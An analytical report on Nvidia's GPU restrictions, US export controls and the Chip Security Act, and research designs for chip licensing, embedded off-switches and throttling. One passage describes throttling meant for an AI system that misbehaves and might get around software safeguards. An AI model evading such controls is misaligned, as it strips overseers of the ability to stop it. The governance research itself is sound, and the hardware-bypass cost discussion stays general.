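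Outsiders removed this limit in October 2026 by exploiting a firmware flaw. The RTX 4090's peak speed for this arithmetic doubled, and an RTX 3090 Ti gained up to 80%. Real programs sped up less. Image generation and prompt processing can run faster, but chatbots generate answers at about the same speed as before.

The contrast between the restrictions Nvidia dropped and those it kept is the best evidence that sales decide the matter. Further support is needed because anyone can say of an abandoned restriction that it must have no longer been profitable. For the mining limiter, the fall in CMP revenue provides independent support. For virtual machines and video encoding, the support is that Nvidia relaxed its limits only partly, allowing one virtual machine per card and twelve encodes. This gave hobbyists most of what they wanted, while businesses that needed either feature on a large scale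 still had to buy professional cards.

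## Nvidia's response when governments ask for limits

Nvidia's response to governments that ask for limits has depended on the kind of limit. When the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, Nvidia quickly designed slower chips that it could still sell there. It argued publicly against American politicians' proposals for controls that would locate a chip or stop it from working. In late 2026, under heavy political pressure, it announced that some customers would have to run software that shows where their GPUs are.

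### Slower chips for China

In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to export an AI chip to China if the chip reached both of two thresholds. The first was an arithmetic score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The second was a speed of 600 GB per second for exchanging data with other chips.

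The A100 reached both thresholds. It could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its links carried 600 GB per second. Nvidia had to get below only one threshold to sell a version without a licence, and it chose to slow the links. Within about a month it released the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed and score as the A100 but links of 400 GB per second, so the rule did not apply to it.

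A single A800 was therefore as fast as a single A100. The slower links mattered only when many chips had to exchange a lot of data, as they do when training a large model. Nvidia made the same change to the H100, cutting its links from 900 to 400 GB per second, and called the result the H800.

The US government closed this gap a year later by dropping the test for links between chips, so the A800 and H800 needed export licences too. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had less than a sixth of the H100's half-precision speed but more memory, 96 GB instead of 80. Memory matters more for running a trained model than for training one, so the H20 was still useful to Chinese AI companies. For consumers, Nvidia made "D" versions of its top GeForce cards. The RTX 4090 D had about 11% fewer active cores than the RTX 4090, which put it just under the arithmetic threshold.

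These product limits are fixed and do not depend on what the buyer runs. An H20 is equally slow for a hospital and an army, in any country. Nvidia did not have to detect forbidden programs, as it did with the mining limiter, or trust buyers to report anything. But the H20's limits have no effect on an H100 smuggled into China.

The reduced chips show that Nvidia will redesign its products to meet a government's limit when doing so lets it keep selling. This was close to ordinary market segmentation, except that the government decided where to divide the market. Nvidia kept as much performance as the rules allowed, and could sell each design only until the government changed the rules. In April 2025 the United States blocked the H20 as well, then allowed it again in July.

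### The Chinese summons

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 chip could be tracked and shut down remotely. A couple of months earlier, an American lawmaker had proposed requiring location checks on AI chips and restricting whether they could start up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any such functions. The following week its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the post was published in English and Chinese and that it also urged American policymakers to drop their proposals. Nvidia's position was that its chips had no kill switch and should never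 have one.

No evidence of a kill switch in the H20 seems to have become public. But a foreign government can't easily check Nvidia's denial, because the company's firmware is closed.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's main argument is that a remote off switch would make its GPUs less secure. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems contain its GPUs. If a government could switch off GPUs remotely, an attacker who gained control of the switch could too. Nvidia calls such a control a single point of failure. It prefers "defense in depth", where several safeguards overlap so that one flaw can't bring down a system. It adds that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, and that governments and industry worked together to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in computer processors.

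This is a good argument against a remote shutdown. A mechanism that could stop thousands of GPUs at once would be very valuable to a hostile government, and researchers have already found flaws in Nvidia's GPU security. The argument is much weaker against a location check, because an attacker who broke into one might learn where a chip was but could not use it to shut down equipment such as a CT scanner.

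Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. It offered strong encryption but let the government obtain the keys. Nvidia recalls that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the government's access undermined users' confidence.

The comparison only partly fits, because Clipper gave the government access to private communications, while neither a location check nor a shutdown has to reveal a customer's data. Clipper's best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. That makes it a better example of owners bypassing a government's control than of hackers taking it over.

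Nvidia's second argument is that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". The Chinese summons supports this, since it came before any law required such controls. A foreign company that fears the United States could shut down its data centre has a reason to buy from someone else. But China also wants to promote its own chipmakers, so its reaction doesn't reliably predict how a bank in Brazil or a university in Germany would respond.

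Nvidia also distinguishes features that users control from those they don't. Some supporters of kill switches compare them to the phone features that let owners find or erase a lost phone. Nvidia replies that those features are optional and that the owner controls them. It compares a GPU with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia does not object to software that monitors a GPU with the customer's knowledge and consent.

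The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves out the kind of control a law would most likely create, one that everyone knows about but the owner can't turn off. Nvidia's warning about "secret" backdoors does not apply to a mechanism that Congress has debated in public. Its objection to permanent controls that users can't change does apply, but Nvidia has built several such controls for its own purposes.

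### The controls Nvidia already had

Critics can reply that Nvidia signs the firmware its GPUs run, operates licence servers and has deliberately slowed one type of program on customers' cards. CNAS made a similar point in January 2024.

Firmware signing is the best counterexample to Nvidia's claim that hard-coded, single-point controls are "always a bad idea". The owner can't remove the signature check, and its security depends on Nvidia keeping its private keys secret. Nvidia accepts that risk, partly because signing protects customers from malicious firmware. But the check only controls which firmware a GPU can load, and gives Nvidia no way to stop a GPU already running in someone else's data centre.

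The vGPU licence comes closer to a remote shutdown, but customers accept it when they buy the software, and it does not control the card itself.

The mining limiter is the hardest of Nvidia's restrictions to reconcile with its defence of user control, because owners had no setting to turn it off. But Nvidia disclosed the limiter before selling the cards, and it worked without a connection to the company, so an attacker could not have used it to shut down a hospital's computers.

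Nvidia's 2014 driver update, which blocked GeForce cards in virtual machines, was probably the closest the company came to imposing a limit on cards that people already owned. Owners could still refuse the update.

The critics are therefore right that Nvidia overrides its customers' wishes when it has a commercial reason to. Its record undermines any general principle that owners should control everything their chips do. The record does not show that Nvidia has a remote kill switch or that one would be safe, and it does not affect the strength of Nvidia's security argument. The comparison works best for limits that Nvidia discloses before the sale and that need no remote command, because Nvidia has repeatedly built limits of that kind.

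### Nvidia starts to require location checks

In December 2025, four months after the blog post, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could also indicate which country a GPU was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

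A year later, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also promised to keep checking at customers' sites that its products were still where they were allowed to be.

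Fleet Intelligence partly fits what Nvidia wrote in 2025. It is software, customers know about it, and it reports on GPUs without stopping them. But Nvidia had defended phone-tracking features as optional, and these customers can no longer choose whether to use Fleet Intelligence.

The requirement is also narrow. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement, and Nvidia sells millions of such GPUs.

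Political pressure probably had a lot to do with the timing. The day after the announcement, House lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, behind closed doors for more than 11 hours (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Two days after that, he testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. Both inquiries concerned the possible diversion of chips to China, including by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Huang testified that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any.

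Huang told the senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers were not sending them there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. If he is right, the chips leave the legal market after Nvidia's customers pass them on, and whoever ends up with them has no reason to run Fleet Intelligence. The tool might still help auditors notice that a customer's GPUs had stopped reporting, but it could not show where a smuggled GPU was if the new owner removed the software.

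In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) acknowledged that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. His tone differed markedly from that of the blog post, which had presented government-mandated controls as a threat to security. But he did not offer to build a control that would disable a smuggled chip.

### The Chip Security Act

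The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use a mechanism that detects illegal diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026. In that version, the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and regular inspections at the buyer's site would count. The Commerce Department would choose among these options and would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

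The quoted requirement is for verification and does not mention disabling a chip, so Nvidia's arguments against kill switches barely apply to this bill. Nvidia might be able to comply without changing its chips, since Fleet Intelligence and site visits already resemble some of the permitted options.

Such a weak requirement might not catch many smugglers. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company that knew when inspectors were coming could move its chips beforehand.

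In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America reported in November that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this."

Foster, who supports the bill, acknowledged that Nvidia never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But his account is plausible, because Nvidia already had a tool that could indicate which country a GPU was in. If his account is accurate, Nvidia let its trade association publicly question what its own engineers considered feasible. It still would not show how well a location check would withstand a determined smuggler.

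The bill's prospects improved when lawmakers moved to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move in July, along with two other export control measures aimed at China. In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the defence bill's restrictions on chip exports to China.

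On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law, but Congress still had to publish and pass the final text.

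### Licensed sales to China

One of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act, threatens Nvidia's sales more directly. According to Faisal, it would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

The bill would tighten a policy that the Trump administration had relaxed a year earlier. In December 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, its second most advanced AI chip, to China in return for a 25% charge, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025). The government was now controlling sales through permission and a fee, so Nvidia did not have to design a slower version. In December 2026 the United States still considered H200 exports case by case, but Faisal reported that Nvidia had stopped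 selling the licensed chips. Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

Nvidia now accepts in principle that Congress should set the limits. In its 30 November announcement, the company said it was confident that Congress, working with the administration, would decide which chips companies could export to "countries of concern" and how many. Huang wrote in his testimony that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully".

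Republican senator Jim Banks, who champions the AI Overwatch Act, doubted this change of position. At the hearing he accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, the Gain AI Act, which Congress had dropped from the previous year's defence package. He asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Nvidia's promise to comply commits it to little beyond obeying the law, and the company can still lobby over what the law should require.

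## Proposals to control AI chips with the same machinery

Researchers have published several designs for controls that could stop or slow a smuggled chip. The simplest reuses the signed firmware and version counters that Nvidia already puts in its data-centre GPUs. Others need new circuits, so Nvidia or another chipmaker would have to cooperate.

### A licence for one chip

The design closest to Nvidia's existing tools is offline licensing, in which a chip checks its operating licence without a network connection. CNAS and the research organisation RAND both described the idea in January 2024, and Petrie then worked out how to add it to existing AI chips with a firmware update.

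Each licence is a small file containing one chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence, and the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) the chip may run. A regulator signs the file with a private key. The matching public key is in the chip's firmware, which the manufacturer signs, so an owner can't replace the key without invalidating the manufacturer's signature.

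A chip with this firmware works as follows:

1. The chip starts up and checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It accepts one only if the regulator's signature is valid, the identity number matches the chip, and the serial number is higher than any the chip has used before.
3. The firmware records the serial number in protected memory and adds the licence's cycles to a meter.
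4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence, and it does no more computing until it has one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At the A100's speed of 1.41 billion cycles per second, that would last about 709,000 seconds, or 8.2 days. Suppose chip 4821 has already used licence 17, and its owner loads licence 18 on the first of the month. The chip runs until the ninth. If the owner edits the licence to allow ten times as many cycles, the signature no longer matches. Copying the licence to chip 4822 fails because the identity number is wrong, and loading it again on chip 4821 fails because each new licence must have a higher number than the last.

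The protected memory records which licences the chip has used, but not how much of the current one is left. If chip 4821 loses power three days into an eight-day licence, the owner loses the remaining five days and needs the next licence, number 19.

This memory may also be scarce. The safest place to record used licences is in spare fuses, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and 8.2-day licences would run out of fuses after about two and a quarter years. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover 18 days, or half a year if the chip had only ten fuses. Longer licences would give a smuggler more time to use a chip after the regulator stopped issuing licences for it.

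A chip without spare fuses could instead generate a random number each time it starts and require the regulator's signature on it. The chip would not need to store a record of old licences, but its owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

Offline licensing is stricter than Nvidia's vGPU licensing, under which an unlicensed machine runs at full speed for 20 minutes. It is also simpler than the mining limiter, because the firmware counts cycles and doesn't have to identify the workload. For the same reason, it can't permit medical research while blocking the training of a dangerous model. The regulator who issues the licences would have to make that decision. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) divides the work similarly for deployed AI systems. The chip counts each use against a signed budget, and people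 elsewhere judge whether the system has done any harm before they renew the budget.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a basic version would take three months to develop and a more robust version six months, and that chipmakers could deploy it within a year. More than two years later, there is no sign that anyone has deployed it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, still urges them to fund or require work that takes chip monitoring beyond prototypes.

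### What the H100 already has

Petrie's design needs a chip that verifies its firmware, rejects older versions, and has protected memory that keeps its contents without power. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL lists the first two. Petrie infers the third, because the chip must store its minimum firmware version somewhere. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the memory has room for licence records.

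There is a little more evidence that Nvidia uses rollback protection in practice. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers using its confidential-computing features on some H100-generation systems that Nvidia does not support downgrades from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

The product brief attributes these protections to the CEC, a security chip separate from the GPU. Nvidia told customers in a notice that data-centre products with the CEC's features removed still have secure boot and rollback protection, which the GPU's own security hardware provides. But these products lose key revocation and the CEC's firmware attestation. A regulator would want attestation to confirm that an owner had installed the licensing firmware and could no longer go back to the old version. The regulator would therefore have to check what can be verified on each GPU model, because the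 three basic features are not enough.

For chips already sold, Petrie suggests requiring the update by law where possible, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases. Those incentives would work on cloud companies that plan to buy more chips, but not on smugglers.

Physical attacks are a further weakness. Nvidia says it added countermeasures in its Turing and Ampere generations against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to cause a mistake they can exploit. Yet Kate's 2026 modification of the CMP 170HX, which has an Ampere chip, relied on fault injection. The H100 is newer and may be harder to attack, but Nvidia's list of countermeasures is weak evidence that it is.

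### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

An attacker who defeats a firmware check can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of independent checks into each chip to remove this weakness.

Each check is a small circuit, or "security block", that controls an essential function of the chip, such as addition or the routing of data. The block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature, then counts down its new allowance as it works. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip's results become useless.

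The design keeps chips disabled unless they are licensed, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. Each licence request includes a new random number, which prevents owners from reusing old licences. If a million chips, with a thousand blocks each, requested licences twice a day for five years, they would generate about 3.65 trillion 128-bit numbers. The chance that a new number matched any of them would be about one in 10²⁶.

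The blocks would also be small. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or a little under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks of that size would use about 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

Petrie evaluated the design on paper by listing possible attacks and a countermeasure for each. The main attacker he considered was a secret project with $1 billion to spend and at least 10,000 chips to unlock. A more ambitious aim was to resist a government. An attacker using fault injection would have to disturb thousands of separate circuits on every chip, each making its checks at random times. On the 170HX, the attacker only had to defeat the protection around the factory settings.

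Having thousands of blocks helps much less against a mistake in their shared design, because one attack might work on all of them, and not at all if someone steals the authority's private key. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several types of block on each chip and requiring several parties to sign each licence. Destroying every copy of the keys would be as serious as theft, because it would permanently disable the chips. Nvidia's objection that a kill switch creates a single point of failure therefore applies to the keys, even though each chip has thousands of switches. Keeping backups in different places would reduce the risk of losing every copy.

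Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that must also resist attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage. Even if each block were five times as large, ten thousand of them would use only 2.5% of the H100's transistors. The harder problem is probably fitting the blocks into a chip without slowing it or creating faults that lock out legitimate users.

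New circuits would also take years to become effective. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chipmakers would need one to four years to add a related mechanism to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. During that time, much of the world's computing capacity would remain outside any such system, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out.

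### Slowing AI by degrees

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that would slow AI work in steps while leaving most other programs usable. It mainly addresses the risk of an AI system that misbehaves while it has broad access to a computer and that might get around any software safeguard. An operator who was unsure of the danger might hesitate to shut down the whole chip, because that would also stop everyone else's programs. Slowing the AI would give people time to investigate.

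The circuits restrict the GPU's internal memory but not its arithmetic units. A language model first processes the user's prompt, then generates its answer one token at a time, and the two phases use memory differently. Ma and Forzani simulated an A100 in detail in software to compare how ten possible restrictions affected both phases, and selected four. The table shows how much speed each phase lost when they cut the restricted resource to an eighth of its normal level or, for delay, increased it eightfold.

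| Restriction | Loss when reading the prompt | Loss when writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller main cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay in reaching that cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer responses from that cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to the memory inside each processing block | 63% | 17% |

An operator would need to combine restrictions to slow both phases severely. Estimates for three complete language models followed the same pattern. The restrictions took full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100, and required negligible extra circuitry.

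Ma and Forzani's circuits apply to every program once someone turns them on, so unlike Nvidia's mining limiter, they don't have to recognise a type of program. They slow AI most because it depends most on the restricted memory. Of the six other programs in the simulation, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics, all but one lost far less speed than the AI did. The exception was a simulation program that also relied heavily on the memory inside the processing blocks. When Ma and Forzani turned off processing cores instead, nearly all the programs slowed down together.

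The slow multiply-and-add instruction on the CMP 170HX worked on the same principle, but users could partly get around it by rewriting their programs. Ma and Forzani expect little room for such workarounds, because the AI programs they simulated already adjust how they divide up their work. They did not test this by trying to rewrite a program for a throttled chip. They also simulated only running AI models, so the effect on training is uncertain. Six sample programs can't represent everything else people do with GPUs.

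Their design also leaves open who or what decides when to slow the chip. One option is a detector on the chip, which would depend on advances in understanding how AI models work and would have the same recognition problem as the mining limiter. The other is a signed command from a trusted authority, but a smuggler could stop it from reaching the chip. Slowing the chip by default when its licence expires would avoid both problems. According to Ansari, RAND's version of offline licensing does something similar by cutting an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance.

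A smaller cut in speed would do less to stop a large operation. If chips lose 80% of their speed, 5,000 of them still have about the computing power of 1,000 unrestricted chips, provided the work divides well. Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the circuits on the chip, so they did not test their design against physical attacks like the one on the 170HX.

### Ratings from April 2026

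Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Off-switches built into the chip and licences that the chip itself enforces both received the second-lowest rating, "requires R&D", which means they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Nobody had manufactured Petrie's security blocks or tested them against a physical attack. Ma and Forzani's simulation, which appeared three months later, is not a prototype either.

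Ansari considered it "near-term" to limit the size of a networked group of chips through equipment outside them, but "speculative" to build the limit into the chips. The built-in version would let each chip communicate quickly with an approved group and at less than 1 GB per second with any other chip.

Nvidia has already built a cruder limit into the A800, whose links are slow no matter which chip they connect to. A selective limit would have to identify approved chips securely and still let the owner replace a broken one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists this as an unsolved problem.

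Even a limit that worked perfectly might lose its value, because methods for training models across distant sites are improving. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though such models are small by current standards.

The ratings are Ansari's own judgement from published research, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Ansari also argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. That standard suits a treaty between countries that accept inspections, but it would not help with smuggled chips, because inspectors would not know where to find them.

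### Which controls would a chipmaker pay for?

Ansari considers off-switches a poor fit for industry self-regulation, because companies are unlikely to change their hardware unless the law requires it. Nvidia did change its hardware voluntarily to restrict mining, but it had a commercial reason. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara and colleagues argue that chipmakers could have similar reasons to support on-chip governance.

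One argument for on-chip governance draws on terms of service such as Nvidia's ban on using GeForce cards in data centres. If a chip could report how its owner was using it, Nvidia could enforce the ban and a regulator could use the same technology to check for forbidden AI work.

Nvidia's own conduct is some evidence against this. It already had signed firmware when it introduced the ban, but does not appear to have used the firmware to enforce it. Perhaps Nvidia thinks the revenue from monitoring would not justify annoying customers.

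The commercial and public interests also concern different products. Nvidia would gain from monitoring GeForce cards, but governments worry mostly about data-centre GPUs, and CNAS recommends on-chip mechanisms mainly for those. A customer that trains an AI model on 100,000 H100s is using them as Nvidia intended, so Nvidia has no terms to enforce.

The interests of chipmakers and regulators overlap more in other areas. Cloud customers already value attestation because it protects their data, and a regulator could use it to check a chip's firmware. A meter and an expiring licence would let a chipmaker charge by use, much as Intel charges to unlock functions on its processors. Owners might also pay for chips that stop working if stolen. Chipmakers could develop much of the machinery for these reasons, though probably not to the standard that on-chip governance needs. A seller can tolerate some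 unpaid use, so it has little reason to spend heavily on protecting chips from attack by a government laboratory.

The chipmaker and the regulator would also disagree about who should issue the licences, because a company that charges by use would want to issue them itself. Petrie argues that chipmakers have a conflict of interest, so they should not make licensing decisions and should only distribute licences that a regulator has signed.

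Pursuing some public goals would directly reduce a chipmaker's sales. A limit on the largest training runs would affect its best customers, who might then need fewer chips. Disabling smuggled chips would remove a source of demand, since Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether or not the buyer later sends it to China. Nvidia would lose little if other customers were waiting for every chip, as gamers were in 2021, but it would lose more in a weaker market.

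*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the same concern as Nvidia about losing foreign customers' trust. It warns that governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may look for alternatives if they associate American chips with built-in enforcement. Rivals in countries such as France or Israel could then gain customers without a better product.

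Governments could compensate chipmakers with market access. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if a chip could prove its location, the United States might not need to extend export controls to countries that smugglers use as a route to China, and chipmakers could keep selling there. CNAS proposed promising such access in advance to companies that build specified security features, and in December 2024 it suggested exempting chips with those features from new restrictions.

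This could be a strong incentive, but only if the company trusts the promise. Suppose a control costs $100 million to develop and drives away customers worth $300 million in profit, but opens a market worth $1 billion in profit a year. The company gains $600 million in the first year. If the government closes the market after three months, the company earns only $250 million from it and ends up $150 million worse off. The reversals over the H20 in 2025 give Nvidia reason to worry that this could happen.

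This kind of incentive would be most useful for off-switches, because chipmakers have little reason to build them and Congress has not tried to require them. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch". That wording may have changed, but if it remains, the bill would leave off-switches voluntary.

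## What the cases share and where they differ

If off-switches stay voluntary, Nvidia's past restrictions are among the few pieces of evidence of which controls it would build and maintain. The table compares the main restrictions.

| Restriction | Who gained | Layer | Who wanted to break it | How long it held | What ended it | Did Nvidia maintain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow double precision on GeForce | Nvidia's scientific-computing sales | Driver, later the circuits | Laboratories | Still in force | Nothing, but AI made it matter less | Yes |
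| 2017 ban on GeForce in data centres | Nvidia's data-centre sales | Licence text | AI companies, rental firms, universities | Still in force, but some firms openly ignore it | Nothing | Yes, with stricter wording |
| vGPU licences | Nvidia's software sales | Driver and licence server | Hobbyists, firms short of licences | In force since 2015, with some unofficial bypasses | Nothing | Yes, with milder penalties since 2020 |
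| Block on GeForce in virtual machines | Quadro and Tesla sales | Driver | Hobbyists, hosting firms | Two years at most before a workaround | Nvidia lifted it | Until 2021 |
| Cap on video encoding | Sales of professional cards | Driver | Game streamers, video companies | Still in force, with bypasses by 2020 | Nothing, but Nvidia raised it from 2 to 12 | Yes, at a looser level |
| Lite Hash Rate limiter | Nvidia's mining-card sales, and gamers | Driver, backed by signed firmware | Miners | 11 weeks until a partial bypass, almost a year until a full one | Ethereum stopped using miners | Until October 2022 |
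| Limits on the CMP 170HX | A100 sales | Chip settings and firmware, plus parts left off the board | Owners who wanted it for AI | Almost five years | Outsiders' modifications in 2026 | No known repair |

Nvidia stood to gain from each of these limits, and there is no sign that it put effort into any of them once that was no longer true.

The deeper limits seem to have lasted longer, but the table can't show that depth was the reason, because miners had a reason to attack the Lite Hash Rate limiter from the start, while few people had much reason to unlock a 170HX before 2026. Slow double precision is the best evidence that depth matters, since no bypass can add circuits that Nvidia left out. Even then, a laboratory that needed double precision could buy a different card instead of trying to bypass the limit.

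CNAS sorts the settings for on-chip governance into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. Companies that use virtual desktops are roughly minimally adversarial, because most want to stay on good terms with Nvidia. A company that quietly trains AI models on GeForce cards in its own building is covertly adversarial. Miners were openly adversarial, since they had nothing to fear if Nvidia knew what they were doing. Nvidia's technical limits have mostly applied to customers who had reasons to comply, or to miners and hobbyists who didn't mind being seen, so we can learn little from them about an owner who has a lot to gain and also needs to hide.

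### When a bypass pays

A bypass is worthwhile when the owner gains more from it than it costs to develop, apply and possibly be punished for. For an owner with *n* cards, the condition is:

*n* × *g* > *D* + *n* × *a* + *p* × *F*

Here *g* is the gain per card, *D* is the cost of developing the bypass, *a* is the cost of applying it to one card, *p* is the chance that the owner gets caught, and *F* is the cost of the punishment. If *g* is larger than *a*, the bypass pays for anyone with more than (*D* + *p* × *F*) / (*g* − *a*) cards. Otherwise, it doesn't pay, however many cards the owner has.

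Software bypasses spread because only one person has to pay *D*. Once a developer publishes the bypass, *D* is zero for every other owner, so someone with a single card can use work that might have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Publishing a hardware modification also saves other people most of the development work, but *a* stays high because someone has to modify every card. One hobbyist needed about 15 hours to modify a 170HX. At that rate, a thousand cards would take 15,000 hours, or about seven and a half years of full-time work for one person. The software unlock, which needed no soldering, had already added roughly $1,000 to the price of a card.

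The table below shows the sum for two businesses in their first year of using a bypass that someone else published. One is a farm with 1,000 RTX 3060 mining cards, and the other rents out 1,000 virtual office desktops. Only the gains are based on reported prices and profits.

| | Mining farm | Desktop rental firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the bypass | $365,000 | $50,000 |
| Installing it and keeping it working (assumed) | $5,000 | $12,000 |
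| Failures (assumed) | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected punishment (assumed) | $0 | $25,000 |
| Result | $350,000 better off | $7,000 worse off |

The estimate of the farm's gain is based on Smith's 2021 estimate that an unrestricted RTX 3060 made about $5 a day in profit. If profit is proportional to mining speed, a card made $2.50 a day with the limiter and $3.50 with the partial bypass, a gain of $1 a day or $365 a year per card. The bypass would still have been profitable even if mining income had fallen by 90%.

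The farm could also have afforded to develop the bypass itself. Assume that development would have cost $200,000, which is also an assumed figure. Each card gains $350 after the other costs, so a farm with more than about 570 cards would recover the $200,000 within a year, while the owner of one card would need more than 500 years.

A developer can earn money without owning any cards, because mining programs commonly keep a small share of their users' earnings. If a program kept 1% of the $3.50 a day earned by each of 100,000 cards (the share and the number of cards are assumptions), it would bring in $3,500 a day and repay the $200,000 in about two months. Nvidia therefore faced a small industry with its own income.

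The desktop firm would save $50 a year on each office licence. Its assumed costs are $12,000 for an engineer to spend five days testing the bypass after each of four updates, at $600 a day, and $20,000 in refunds and lost customers from one bad failure. The firm also has a 5% chance of getting caught, which would cost it $500,000 in legal fees, back payments and lost business.

This result is much less certain than the farm's. If the chance of getting caught were 1%, the expected punishment would fall to $5,000 and the firm would be $13,000 better off with the bypass. But its managers would be taking on a legal risk, and possibly security holes on every customer's desktop, to save about $1 a month per desktop. Many would prefer to pay for the licences and keep Nvidia's support.

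Whether the bypass pays depends heavily on the licence price. A workstation licence costs $250 a year, so the same firm would save $250,000, and the bypass would pay unless its costs were more than four times as high. Nvidia's low price for office desktops is therefore part of why customers comply. A regulator can't reduce the gain from breaking a rule on AI chips in the same way, because that gain depends on what the chips can do.

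### Data-centre AI chips as an enforcement setting

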